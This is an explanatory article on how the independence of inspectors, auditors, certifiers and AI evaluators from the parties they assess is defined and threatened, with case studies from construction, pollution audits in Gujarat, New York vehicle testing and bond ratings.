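# Independence of Third-Party Monitors and Auditors from the Parties They Assess

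## What makes a monitor independent

A third-party monitor is a person or organisation that checks someone else's work and reports on it to people who cannot check it themselves. Examples include building inspectors, financial auditors, product certifiers and outside groups that test AI systems. A monitor is independent to the degree that the assessed party, the company or person whose work is being checked, cannot influence the report's contents. In practice, the assessed party often has some influence. It may choose the monitor, pay the fee, decide which documents the monitor sees, or ask for changes before anyone else reads the report.

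The Lacrosse tower, an apartment block in Melbourne, is an example. Its developer signed a consultancy agreement with Gardner Group, the private building surveyor who would issue the building permit, and later transferred that agreement to the builder (Urban Lawyers, *Surveyor, Architect And Fire Engineer Found Liable For Lacrosse Tower Fire*). The surveyor approved combustible cladding when it issued the permit for one stage of the works (Oxford Law Blogs, 2019). In November 2014 a resident's cigarette butt started a fire that climbed the cladding to the roof, and 211 apartment owners and owners' corporations sued (Maddocks, *Lacrosse Tower combustible cladding VCAT decision*). A tribunal assigned 33% of the responsibility to the surveyor (Corrs, *Consultants in construction industry remain in the line of fire*).

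The breach was a failure of care and skill, and the finding does not establish that Gardner Group was biased in favour of a paying client. The case does show how ordinary the arrangement is. In England, too, developers of most buildings may still choose who approves their work. The Building Control Independent Panel (2026), which the government set up after the Grenfell Tower fire, wants to remove that choice in the long run.

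The Lacrosse owners could hardly have checked the cladding themselves. Buyers see a finished wall, and few have the test data and training needed to tell a combustible panel from a safe one. Even a buyer who was an engineer would not pay for a private survey of the whole facade, and it would be absurd for two hundred buyers to each commission one. Lenders, insurers and firefighters are in a similar position, so they and the buyers all rely on one monitor's report.

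The gap is wider with AI models. A hospital that wants to use a new model usually cannot examine it before release, and companies often keep their internal evaluations private, as NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, observed in *Independent Evaluations* (2024). Thorough testing also takes scarce people and time. The UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) said in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that its deepest tier of tests, in which domain experts probe a model by hand, can take several weeks. Someone who relies on a report of such tests therefore has little other evidence about the model.

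### Parties and independence

The terms first, second and third party come from conformity assessment, which means demonstrating that something meets stated requirements. Under the definitions of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2020), the provider of a thing performs a first-party check on it. Someone with a user's interest in the thing, such as a purchaser, performs a second-party check. Someone who is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the thing performs a third-party check.

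If a company hires an outside consultant to run its internal audit and controls the consultant's work, ISO still counts the audit as first-party. ISO also lists regulators that enforce product law as second parties, because they represent users. Most people outside the standards trade would call a government tester a third party, and AISI and most writers on AI evaluation use "third party" in this looser sense.

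Whether a monitor counts as a third party therefore depends entirely on whether it is "independent", which ISO defines narrowly as free from another's "control or authority". A developer who pays a surveyor's fee does not obviously control the surveyor, so a firm in Gardner Group's position could probably qualify as a third party under this definition. ISO uses a separate term, impartiality, for objectivity about the outcome.

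Accountants have a wider definition. IESBA (2025), the board that writes the international code of ethics for accountants, divides independence into two parts. Independence of mind, which many people call independence in fact, is the state in which a person can reach a conclusion unaffected by influences that compromise professional judgement. Independence in appearance means avoiding circumstances so significant that a "reasonable and informed third party" would probably conclude that the monitor's integrity, objectivity or scepticism had suffered. This third party is imaginary. They need not be an accountant, but they know enough to weigh the facts. (Legislators who write rules for AI evaluators have begun drafting definitions of their own.)

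A monitor can judge honestly without appearing independent, and the reverse is also possible. One inspector might readily fail her best client's staircase, while another with no client to please passes a bad one to avoid an argument. Appearance still matters, mostly because nobody can examine a state of mind, while a contract or a shareholding leaves a record. A truthful report also does no good if its intended readers have sound reasons to doubt it. The drawback is that rules about appearance will exclude some people who would have judged honestly, and in a small field those may be the people who know the most.

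### Competence and access are separate things

A monitor with no ties to the party it assesses can still write an unreliable report. IESBA lists competence and due care as a separate principle from objectivity, and the refurbishment of Grenfell Tower, the London block where a fire killed 72 people in 2017, shows why. The surveyor who approved the cladding worked for the local council, not the builder. The public inquiry heard that he was "swamped", with 130 projects under review at once and complex work of a kind he had never handled, according to Inside Housing's *Austerity measures left council inspector who approved Grenfell ‘reviewing 130 projects’*. He did not read the cladding and insulation specifications in full before approving them, according to Inside Housing's *Grenfell building control inspector ‘fell below the standards of a competent surveyor’*.

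The Grenfell council's surveyor was overworked, but his independence was also in question. The Building Control Independent Panel sees an inherent conflict of interest when councils both lead large building projects and police them, and it cites the Grenfell council as the inquiry's example. Still, cutting every tie between the surveyor and the council's building programme would not have given him time to read the file.

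The third factor is access, and a company's own testers usually have the most. NTIA judged in 2024 that internal evaluations of AI were more mature than independent ones, but it also warned that entities evaluating themselves may be more forgiving than outsiders. An academic who can only query the public version of a model can write anything but see very little. AISI fell between the two. It said third-party evaluators gain legitimacy from having no conflicts of interest, but it named tight timelines before a model's release as a key challenge. It also considered the science too young for any evaluator, however independent, to certify a system as safe.

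### Five threats

IESBA sorts the ways judgement can go wrong into five threats, rather than trying to list every improper relationship. The examples below are invented.

| Threat | What could happen | On a building site | At a software or AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | A financial or other interest sways the monitor | An inspector earns most of her income from one housebuilder | An evaluator owns shares in the company whose model it tests |
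| Self-review | The monitor fails to judge properly work that it, or its firm, did earlier | An engineer inspects foundations that her own firm designed | A consultancy tests the safety filter it helped to build |
| Advocacy | The monitor promotes the client's position until objectivity suffers | A certifier argues for a developer's scheme at a public hearing, then certifies it | An evaluator lobbies for a company's preferred bill, then audits the company |
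| Familiarity | A long or close relationship makes the monitor too sympathetic or too accepting | After ten years together, an inspector takes the site manager's word for what is behind the plaster | A tester reviews the work of the team she left last spring |
| Intimidation | Real or perceived pressure deters the monitor from acting objectively | A developer mentions that a rival inspector would have passed the staircase | A company hints that critical evaluators will lose early access to its models |

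One relationship can create several threats to independence at once. Mondaq's *What Is Considered ‘Defective Works’ And The Importance Of Expert Witness Independence* describes a case that a New South Wales court dealt with in March 2026. A property company was suing its builder over three houses and retained an expert on geothermal heating. The expert wrote at least 12 drafts of his first report and accepted comments from the company's sole director, some of them on technically significant matters. After that report, he also did consulting work for the company on repairing the same systems. In IESBA's terms, this looks like at least an advocacy threat and a self-interest threat. The judge gave the expert's opinion little weight and preferred the builder's expert wherever the two differed. The company's expert was tied to the builder's opponent rather than to the builder whose work he was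 assessing, but the threats to independence work the same way. The problem came to light only because a court could look at his drafts and cross-examine him, which most readers of an inspection report cannot do.

Under the IESBA code, a threat does not automatically disqualify an accountant, who first assesses whether it is at an acceptable level. If it is too high, the code allows three responses: remove the circumstance that creates the threat, apply safeguards that reduce it to an acceptable level, or decline or end the work. This leaves room for sensible judgement in unusual cases. Its weakness is that the accountant, who may want to keep the client, has to imagine what a reasonable outsider would think.

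The five threats also all concern the monitor's judgement. None of them quite covers the assessed party's control over what the monitor sees. If a builder shows a scrupulous inspector only three good flats, she can report truthfully on those and still miss defects in the others. This may well be the larger worry for AI evaluators, who depend on the company for access to the model itself.

### Inspection bodies of type A, B and C

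Standards bodies judge independence by corporate structure, rather than by threats to it as accountants do. ISO/IEC 17020 is the international standard for organisations that carry out inspections, and accreditation bodies, which vouch for inspectors, assess them against it. ISO (2026) published the third edition, now in force, in March 2026. It replaces independence types A, B and C with type A and type non-A. Inspectors have three years to switch, so the old categories will remain in use for a while. Ireland's accreditor, INAB, will withdraw accreditations under the 2012 edition on 30 March 2029, according to its *Transition Requirements for Inspection Bodies to ISO/IEC 17020:2026* (2026).

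Type A is the strict category. According to *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 Gap Analysis* (2026) by NATA, Australia's accreditor, a type A body and its staff may not design, manufacture, supply, install, buy, own, use or maintain the items they inspect, or similar competing items. The body may not belong to a legal entity that does any of these things. If a separate company does any of them, the body may not be linked to it by a contract that confers control. Links through common owners, shared board appointees or a common boss are allowed only where they cannot influence the result of an inspection.

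The list is long, but it doesn't cover who chooses the inspector or who pays the fee. A private surveyor who only inspects buildings could apparently qualify as type A even if developers choose and pay her for every job. NATA quotes other clauses that would apply to her, including a general duty to keep commercial and financial pressure from compromising impartiality and a ban on paying inspection staff in ways that influence results. But these clauses don't stop a developer from hiring a different surveyor next time. Whether that freedom changes what inspectors write is an empirical question.

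Under the 2012 edition, a type B body was a separate unit inside an organisation that inspected only for that organisation, such as the inspection department of a refinery. A type C body was also part of an organisation involved with the items it inspected, but it could sell inspections to outsiders. The new edition applies one set of rules to every body that does not qualify as type A. The organisation must keep responsibility for inspection adequately separate from its other activities, and no one may inspect an item they also make or maintain. NATA notes an exception to this last rule where an inspection scheme explicitly permits the overlap and the results do not suffer.

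An in-house inspector can hold accreditation. *New ISO 17020 Standard Introduced* (2026), from CITA, the international association of vehicle inspection bodies, explains that the standard requires every inspection body to be impartial but sorts independence into categories. An inspection department must be identifiable within its company and, when it inspects for that company, must work under internal agreements instead of a contract. There is a fair case for allowing this, since in-house inspectors know the plant and can look at it every day, and accreditation brings an outside check on their competence and procedures. But the company that wants the item to pass still sets their salaries and decides their promotions, whatever their reporting line. Anyone who sees "accredited to ISO/IEC 17020" on a certificate should find out which type of independence the inspector met, and for which activity,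 since one body may be type A for some inspections and non-A for others.

### Where the ties are

A tie is any relationship through which the assessed party can reward, punish, inform or edit the monitor. Threats operate inside the monitor's head, but outsiders can look for ties in contracts, payrolls and share registers. These are the places to look:

- Who appoints and dismisses the monitor. A developer who can choose among inspectors can choose a gentler one for the next building, and the current inspector knows it.
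- Who pays. The money can come from the assessed party, from the people who rely on the report, from a levy on the whole industry or from the state.
- What other business exists between the two. A consulting contract may be worth far more than the inspection fee, and it may leave the monitor reviewing its own advice.
- Who the people are. Inspectors have former employers, friends and relatives, and sometimes hopes of a job with the company they are inspecting. A cooling-off period, a compulsory gap between working for a company and monitoring it, addresses some of this.
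- Who controls evidence and publication. The assessed party may decide which rooms, records or model versions the monitor sees, and may have the right to redact the report, that is, to remove passages before the public reads it.
- Where the monitor works. Some regulators let a manufacturer's own employees do part of the approval work, and some AI companies have agreed to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company for a time.
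- Who checks the monitor. An accreditor may review an inspector's methods, or a second inspector may repeat part of the job without warning, which is known as a backcheck. If nobody does either, a false report can stand until something catches fire.

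## How choosing and paying the monitor changes what it reports

Once a developer has signed a contract with an inspector, the fee for the current job is fairly safe, but the developer can still withhold future jobs. *Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981) makes these future fees central to its economic account of auditors' independence, and the account also applies to most monitors whom the assessed party hires.

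Changing auditors costs a client money because the new auditor has to learn its business and books, and the client's staff have to spend time teaching it. The incumbent has already learned them, so it can charge a little more than the remaining work costs without driving the client away. Each client it keeps is therefore worth several years of extra profit, which economists call a quasi-rent. The more of this profit an auditor expects, the more reason it has to fear losing the client, even if the client never makes a threat.

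### What an honest report costs the monitor

Suppose an inspection firm makes a profit of $50,000 a year from one client and expects to keep that client for six more years. The firm finds a serious defect. Reporting it would raise the chance that the client dismisses the firm from 10% to 55%. The firm's future profit from the client is 6 × $50,000 = $300,000, so the 45-percentage-point increase in risk costs it an expected $135,000.

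Leniency carries a risk too. If someone later discovers that the firm kept quiet, it may face a lawsuit, lose its licence or lose other clients. Put that loss at $3 million. Honesty then pays only when

chance of discovery × $3,000,000 > $135,000,

which means a chance of discovery above 4.5%. A firm might easily put the chance lower than that for a fault behind finished plaster. (Discounting future profits at 10% a year cuts the $135,000 to about $98,000 and the threshold to about 3.3%, which doesn't change the picture much.)

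More generally, honesty is more profitable than leniency when d > r × P × n / L. Here d is the chance that leniency is discovered, r is the amount by which honesty raises the chance of dismissal, P is the yearly profit from the client, n is the number of years at stake and L is the loss if leniency is discovered. The table below changes one assumption at a time. In it, the $3 million represents the future profit from ten other clients of the same size, all of whom leave if the leniency is discovered.

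| Illustrative case | Expected cost of an adverse report | Loss if someone discovers leniency | Chance of discovery above which honesty pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client chooses; ten other clients | $135,000 | $3 million | 4.5% |
| Client chooses; two other clients | $135,000 | $600,000 | 22.5% |
| Client chooses; forty other clients | $135,000 | $12 million | 1.1% |
| Outside body appoints for two years, then the client chooses | $90,000 | $3 million | 3% |
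| Outside body appoints throughout, at a fixed fee | $0 | $3 million | Anything above zero |

DeAngelo's main conclusion, shown in the first three rows, is that large audit firms should be more independent because they have more clients to lose. An auditor's other clients act as a bond, which it forfeits if it is caught cheating for one client. But a partner whose bonus depends on one big client may behave as though the firm had no others. The argument also assumes that the other clients would leave a lenient auditor, when some of them might prefer one.

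The last row shows why reformers care so much about appointment. If a regulator assigns the inspector and fixes the fee, the client has no future fees to withhold, and an honest report costs the inspector nothing. In this calculation, who chooses the monitor matters more than who pays. A client has little leverage over an inspector it did not choose, even if it pays the set fee, but a client who chooses freely keeps its leverage even if a central fund pays. A consulting contract with the same client would enlarge P. For an AI evaluator who charges nothing, early access to the next model could have the same effect as a fee.

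Some problems remain when someone other than the client appoints the inspector. An inspector with a guaranteed fee may skip the tests and keep the money. The client can still offer a bribe, and an inspector whom the client cannot dismiss is well placed to demand one. A reform that changes only who appoints the inspector could therefore plausibly fail, and the best experiment changed several things at once.

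### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In Gujarat, a state in western India, industrial plants with high potential to pollute must file an environmental audit every year. The plant hires and pays the auditor, who visits in three seasons, measures air and water pollution and reports to the state regulator. The Gujarat High Court set up the system in 1996 with safeguards that seem sensible: auditors need recertification every two years, no firm may audit the same plant more than three years running, and the regulator can strike off an auditor who files false reports.

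Before running the study in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues talked to regulators, auditors and plants, who all agreed that the audits were unreliable. Plants that stayed under the old system reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At the lower price, some auditors were presumably not taking all the readings they reported.

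The experiment covered all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that were subject to these audits by private firms, and it ran through the audit years 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly put 233 plants under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
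- A central pool, which the researchers had raised, paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. This covered the cost of a real audit and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically ten days or so after the original visit. Auditors knew that these backchecks could happen.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the backchecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so average pay stayed the same.

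Near the end of the second year, the same colleges also checked plants still under the old rules, whose auditors had no warning that this might happen. The researchers then had two measurements of the same pollutant at the same plant, one from an auditor the plant had chosen and one from a college with nothing to gain.

For particulate matter (dust and soot from boiler stacks), auditors under the old rules reported 7% of plants over the legal limit, while the backchecks found 59% over it. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just below the limit, with 73% falling between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the backcheck readings. A plant reported as barely legal attracts less attention than one reported as spotless. Across all pollutants, auditors reported compliance 29 percentage points more often than the backchecks did.

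Under the new rules that gap shrank by 23 points, or about 80%, but some false reporting continued. In the reformed group, 39% of auditors' particulate readings still fell in the narrow band below the limit, compared with 14% of backchecks.

Better auditors signing up for the reformed scheme cannot explain the improvement, because some firms worked under both sets of rules at once (nine in the first year and fifteen in the second). Duflo and colleagues compared reports from the same firm and found that those for reformed plants were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance than those for plants that had hired the firm themselves. This is probably the study's most useful result for anyone who thinks the answer is to find inspectors of better character, because the firms' staff and training were the same under both sets of rules.

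About six months after the last audit visits, a separate survey measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings spread). Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

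That pattern makes sense given how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where the excess was below half the limit. Plants with the highest readings therefore had the most to lose from truthful reports. The estimated average fall also depends on a few control plants with extreme readings. Capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves it, although the researchers give reasons to think the extreme values were real.

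#### What the design cannot separate

The researchers introduced assignment, central payment and backchecks together, so the experiment could not measure how much each contributed. They had too few plants to test the parts separately, and they doubted that some would work alone. For example, central payment without assignment would still let plants choose a lenient auditor, and auditors who were paid more but not backchecked could keep the extra money instead of spending it on better audits.

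There are some hints about the effects of the reform's individual parts. Accuracy pay began a year after the other changes, and the pollution levels in the reformed group's audit reports then rose by 0.26 standard deviations, after allowing for trends. Plants had no obvious reason to become dirtier on that date, so the auditors had probably become more truthful. This comparison over time is weaker evidence than the random assignment, because something else could have changed at the same time. Backchecks may also have improved accuracy on their own. Auditors who had recently had a reading checked became more accurate at plants under the old rules, apparently because they realised that checks could happen there too.

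The Gujarat study supports a package in which the plant loses control of the appointment, the fee covers the work and someone repeats part of the measurement. It does not prove that independent payment works by itself. The researchers' rough estimate put the package's costs at about $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300, though they call these numbers far from definitive. They also warn that the effect could fade over time if the people doing backchecks began colluding with the auditors.

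Some features of the setting also make the result hard to apply elsewhere. A second person can measure pollution again a few days later, but can't check many building defects, or a judgement about whether an AI system is safe enough, in the same way. The old system was unusually corrupt, so there was a lot of room for improvement. The researchers picked some of the control plants for backchecks because those plants' auditors also worked in the reformed group, so the 29-point gap may not hold for Gujarat as a whole.

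### Vehicle testers in New York

The Gujarat study compared a market in which the client chooses the monitor with one in which it does not. Vehicle emissions testing in New York provides evidence on what happens as the client gets more monitors to choose from. Drivers must have their cars tested and can use any of thousands of private garages. The state fixes the price of the test (about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere), so garages can compete by passing more cars but not by charging less.

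The test fee hardly matters to the garage, which mostly wants the driver's repair and servicing work. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) cite an estimate of over $2,200 a year for servicing and repairs on a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee. They also found that drivers whose car failed the test were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the following year. This repeat business is the stream of future profit DeAngelo described, in a market with millions of small clients.

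The researchers analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. After controlling for make, model, age, mileage and neighbourhood, they found that each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised the chance of a pass by about 0.09 percentage points. Because 93% of cars pass, this means roughly one extra pass for every hundred cars that would otherwise fail. The first nearby rival had about three times the average effect.

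A higher pass rate is not direct evidence of cheating. Garages in busy areas may see better cars or do better repairs, and nobody retested the cars to check, whereas engineering colleges did retests in Gujarat. Bennett and colleagues therefore looked at 442 testing stations where competition should not matter, because they served only the vehicles of a police force, university or utility and had no customers to lose. Having more garages nearby did not raise pass rates at these stations.

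The study also compared cars by how easy it was to cheat on their tests. The test reads the car's own computer, and a mechanic can erase the stored fault codes beforehand. Erasing them leaves several of the car's self-checks incomplete until someone has driven it for a while. Cars from model years 1996 to 2000 could pass with two incomplete self-checks, while later ones could have only one, so the trick worked better on the older cars. Almost all of the effect of competition was in these older cars. Age may explain part of this difference, since owners of old cars have more reason to worry about failing and to shop around, but the difference and the result for fleet stations are together hard to explain innocently.

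Each nearby rival had at least three times as much effect on a new garage's pass rate as on an established garage's, although new garages with no rivals nearby were stricter than average. The state carried out nearly 7,000 checks on garages in 2010, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109, but the risk of being caught was apparently still too low to stop some garages from passing vehicles that should have failed.

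Competition also explains only part of the leniency. Earlier studies that Bennett and colleagues cite, from California, Mexico and New York, estimated that 20% to 50% of cars that should fail pass fraudulently. A garage with no nearby rival may still pass a car that should fail if its owner is a good repair customer. Giving drivers fewer testers to choose from would probably help a little, but garages would still need to please drivers.

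### Bond ratings before and after issuers paid

The payer rarely changes while the monitor stays the same, but this happened with bond ratings, which are opinions about how likely a borrower is to repay. Rating agencies once made their money by selling ratings to investors. Moody's began charging the borrowers, known as issuers, in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did so in 1974.

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used those four years as a natural experiment. They compared S&P's and Moody's ratings of the same bonds, to control for most differences between bonds. While S&P charged investors and Moody's charged issuers, S&P's ratings were lower. Once S&P also charged issuers, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared.

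Jiang and colleagues found that S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that would bring it higher fees or that had lower credit quality. A conflict of interest should appear in these bonds, because S&P has more to lose when fees are large and weak issuers have more to gain from a generous rating. A change in S&P's method could also have raised ratings, but it would probably have affected bonds more generally.

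Still, comparing two opinions doesn't show which is more accurate. S&P may have been too harsh before 1974, in which case higher ratings could have been more accurate. Defaults provide a better test. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that firms with a longer history with a rating agency had better ratings than otherwise similar firms, but did not default less often. If the agencies had learned that these firms were sounder than they looked, fewer of them should have defaulted. However, a long relationship is different from a change in who pays, and the firms may have earned better ratings by learning to present themselves well, even if no one at the agency was worried about fees.

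The Progressive Policy Institute, a US think tank, argues that payment by issuers produces a stronger and less biased signal than payment by investors or government sponsorship. Part of its evidence is that even in the 2008–09 financial crisis, better ratings went with lower default rates over ten years, including among the mortgage securities central to it. This shows that the ratings carried information, but it doesn't rule out inflated ratings, because an agency that raised every rating by one step would keep the bonds in the right order while making all of them look safer.

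The defenders have a stronger argument when they say that investors have interests too. An investor who holds a bond wants it rated well, while one who is betting on a fall in its price wants it rated badly. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes an experiment in which participants' ratings leaned towards the paying client's position even when that client was an investor. The bias shrank when the rated company had more sophisticated investors who could scrutinise the rating. Charging a different interested party may therefore change the direction of the bias without removing it.

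### Bias that nobody intends

The $135,000 calculation assumes that the monitor knows the truth and decides whether to report it. Many people who slant a report probably never make that decision. They look at ambiguous evidence while hoping for a particular answer, and that answer comes to seem reasonable.

Two accountants, one hired by a small company's seller and the other by its buyer, might value the company differently from the same books. The seller's accountant might look for reasons why sales will grow, while the buyer's looks for reasons why they won't, and each could find some. A private reward for accuracy should bring their figures together if they are exaggerating to please their clients, but the gap would remain if each believes their own figure. In the experiment that the CLS Blue Sky Blog describes, participants may have sincerely leaned towards the client, though they may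 also have shaded their ratings knowingly.

Fines and licence checks deter monitors who weigh the chance of being caught, but not those who sincerely think their reports are fair. Disclosing a conflict of interest does not change how those monitors see the evidence either. Preventing monitors from taking a side should work better, as should having someone neutral repeat the judgement.

It is hard to say how strong sincere bias is among working monitors. Training and legal duties might reduce it, but a ten-year relationship that includes lunches and a large fee might make it much worse.

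Duflo and colleagues present the Gujarat experiment as a partial test of Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein's 1997 argument that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The same audit firms reported more truthfully when their incentives changed, so their ties to clients had not made truthful reporting impossible. But much of the false reporting looks deliberate, since an auditor who writes down a reading without taking a sample knows the reading is invented. The experiment gives strong evidence about fabrication but little about sincere bias, which probably matters more where the monitor has to judge a valuation, a crack in a wall or an ambiguous test of an AI model.

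### Whether reputation keeps monitors honest

Defenders of client-chosen monitors have a good reply, which is that a report is valuable only because its readers believe it. If an inspector passes everything, its certificate will soon impress no one, and clients will stop paying for it. On this view, a monitor's reputation is its main asset, and it would be foolish to risk it for one client. DeAngelo makes a version of this argument about large firms, which have more to lose from a damaged reputation because they have many clients.

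Reputation can discourage leniency only if readers find out about it and the client cares what they think. Neither condition held for car inspections in New York. Drivers need a pass to keep their cars on the road legally, not to impress anyone, so a reputation for leniency brings a garage more customers. If the reputation argument were right, the newest garages should have been trying to earn a good name, since they didn't yet have one. Instead, they became more lenient in response to nearby rivals.

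In Gujarat, similarly, plants had to file an audit, but the regulator had so little faith in the audits that it mostly reviewed them as a formality. A plant gained nothing from hiring a more credible auditor if nobody believed any of them, so it might as well hire a cheap one who would report what it wanted. Duflo and colleagues do report some evidence from a companion study that auditors known for accuracy could charge higher prices, but that premium did not stop the market as a whole from producing false reports.

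Bond ratings are a much better case for the argument that reputation keeps monitors honest. A few large agencies rate thousands of bonds, professional investors read the ratings, and defaults eventually expose mistakes. There are signs that reputation does some good here. S&P would probably have raised all its ratings after 1974 if it had cared only about pleasing issuers, but it did not. Mählmann found that investors paid less for bonds from firms that had long relationships with their rating agency, so they had noticed that these ratings deserved less trust.

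But reputation did not stop the agencies from giving better ratings where fees were higher. More competition does not seem to help either. Bennett and colleagues cite Becker and Milbourn (2011), who found that bond ratings rose after a third agency entered the market. Competition pushes agencies to serve their customers better, but those customers are the bond issuers, who want higher ratings.

In frontier AI, too, a company that hopes to reassure a wary hospital or insurer may want a credible report from an auditor whom outsiders trust, while a company that only needs to meet a legal requirement may want a lenient auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for standard terms, rather than reliance on reputation, to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. It also calls for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent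 on the companies they audit.

Investors who distrusted a rating could at least pay less for the bond, but a family renting a tenth-floor flat cannot similarly adjust for a lenient fire inspection, because it is unlikely to know who the inspector was.

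## Who appoints inspectors, certifiers and monitors in construction

Building laws and construction contracts differ in who chooses the monitor, even where the monitors do similar work. Across most of the United States, the owner of a building hires the firm that tests its concrete. In England and New South Wales, the developer of an ordinary block can choose who approves it. Under a widely used international contract, the client appoints an engineer who must rule fairly on claims against that client. In New York, a public agency may choose a monitor and have the contractor pay.

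| Monitor | Who appoints | Who pays | Who can dismiss | Who receives the report or decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special inspector, United States | Owner or owner's agent, subject to the building official's approval | Owner | Owner; the official can also withdraw approval | Lead designer and building official |
| Private approver, England (most buildings) | Client for the building work | Client | Client, on limited grounds during a job | Client and local council |
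| Building Safety Regulator, England (higher-risk buildings) | Statute | Applicant, through official charges | Nobody on the project | Applicant |
| Private certifier, New South Wales | Owner or developer | Owner or developer | Owner or developer, but during a job only with the certifier's agreement or the state's approval | Owner or developer, and local council |
| Engineer under a FIDIC contract | Client | Client | Client, after notice to the contractor | Client and contractor |
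| Dispute board under a FIDIC contract | Client and contractor jointly | Half each | Client and contractor acting together | Client and contractor |
| Integrity monitor, New York | Public agency chooses or approves | Often the contractor | Public agency | Public agency |

Future residents appear nowhere in this table, unless they happen to own the building while it goes up.

### Special inspections in the United States

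The International Building Code is a model code that American states and cities adopt, usually with changes. Its Chapter 17 requires special inspections of work where a mistake could be serious and hard to see later, such as structural welding, high-strength bolts and concrete. These are in addition to visits by the city's own building official. According to the International Code Council, which publishes the code, most building departments do not plan to employ a team with the expertise to do special inspections. They authorise outside agencies instead, and can ask those agencies to hold accreditation.

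The City of Bellevue's *International Building Code Section 1704.2 amended* requires the owner or the owner's agent, "other than the contractor", to hire the inspection agency and identify it to the building official. Commentary from the International Code Council explains that a contractor who hired or paid the inspector would create a conflict of interest for both of them. The code also requires the agency to be independent of the contractor and to disclose possible conflicts. These steps happen early because the owner or agent must file the International Code Council's *Statement of Special Inspections* before the city will issue a permit.

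Under the City of Tega Cay's *Tega Cay Special Inspection Form*, from a small city in South Carolina, the inspector reports to the lead designer and the building official, not only to the person who pays. The inspector also tells the contractor about defects straight away. This is sensible because the contractor can correct them quickly, for example by having a welder redo a bad weld the next morning, but it also gives the inspector and the foreman a chance to settle problems between themselves.

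An owner is a better client for an inspector than a contractor is, but the owner also has a stake in the results. A university that will use a laboratory for fifty years has good reason to want sound concrete, while a developer who plans to sell all the flats within a year of completion has less reason, and a failed test may delay the sales.

#### When the owner is also the builder

The code has an exception that covers many of those developers. Under the Virginia Administrative Code, the contractor may employ the agency "where the contractor is also the owner". A housebuilder that buys land, builds on it and sells the homes fits that description. F&R, a firm that carries out these inspections, warns in *Should the Contractor Employ the Special Inspector?* that a contractor in this position may refuse to share the reports with others on the project team. The building official should still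 get them, but a structural engineer or a lender might not.

The problem is harder to see when the owner and the contractor belong to the same group of companies. Suppose that Harbour Land owns a site, Harbour Build puts up a tower on it, and the same three directors run both companies. Harbour Land can hire the inspection agency and comply with section 1704.2, because it is not the contractor. The agency looks independent because it has no shares in Harbour Build and has never worked for it. Yet the directors, who gain from a quick pass, have chosen the agency and will decide whether to use it on the next tower. The building official can refuse to approve an agency, but may not know who controls Harbour Land.

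Chicago has dropped the restriction and lets the contractor employ the special inspection agency even if the contractor does not own the building. The agency must still give the owner written evidence of its qualifications before construction starts.

### The Testwell fraud

In February 2010 a jury convicted Testwell Laboratories, New York City's main concrete-testing firm, of filing false reports on concrete strength. The filings concerned more than 100 projects, including the Freedom Tower and the Second Avenue subway, according to ENR's *New York Concrete Test Firm Convicted for Some False Filing*.

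To test concrete, a technician usually casts a sample of the wet mix in cylinders, lets them harden for about 28 days and crushes them in a press. The result is the pressure at which they break, in pounds per square inch (psi). The client sees only this number, and the next floor may already have been built on the concrete when the result arrives.

JLC's *New York City Concrete Testing Firm Convicted of Faking Tests* reports that a client, the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, found lower concrete strengths in its own tests than the testing firm Testwell had certified. Between May and September 2006, Testwell certified every time that the concrete had reached at least 12,000 psi. The Port Authority's tests then averaged around 10,000 psi, and only a third of the pours ever reached 12,000. Cores drilled from concrete already in place tested at 9,000 psi. Cores tend to test weaker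 than cylinders, so the American Concrete Institute's code accepts an average of 85% of the specified strength, but the Port Authority's cores were well below the 10,200 psi this would require.

No disaster followed, and city officials said they had retested the new Yankee Stadium and more than 20 other projects and found them safe (NBC New York, *Concrete-Test Co. Guilty in NYC Landmarks Case*). Testwell attributed the allegations to contract disputes, honest errors and common industry practices, but the jury convicted the company, its chief executive and its vice president of enterprise corruption (ENR, *New York Concrete Testing Firm Found Guilty of Racketeering*). The chief executive received a sentence of seven to 21 years in prison (Jacobs, 2010). Appeals over the enterprise corruption verdicts were still going on in 2014.

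Prosecutors accused Testwell of defrauding its own customers, as The Architect's Newspaper's *Concrete wrongdoing set in stone* (2010) noted, so its case differs from that of an inspector who shades findings to please a builder. A laboratory that charges for a test and invents the result saves the same money whether the owner or the contractor hired it, so rules about appointment do nothing to stop this kind of fraud. Repeat testing can, which is presumably why the Gujarat reformers added backchecks to random assignment.

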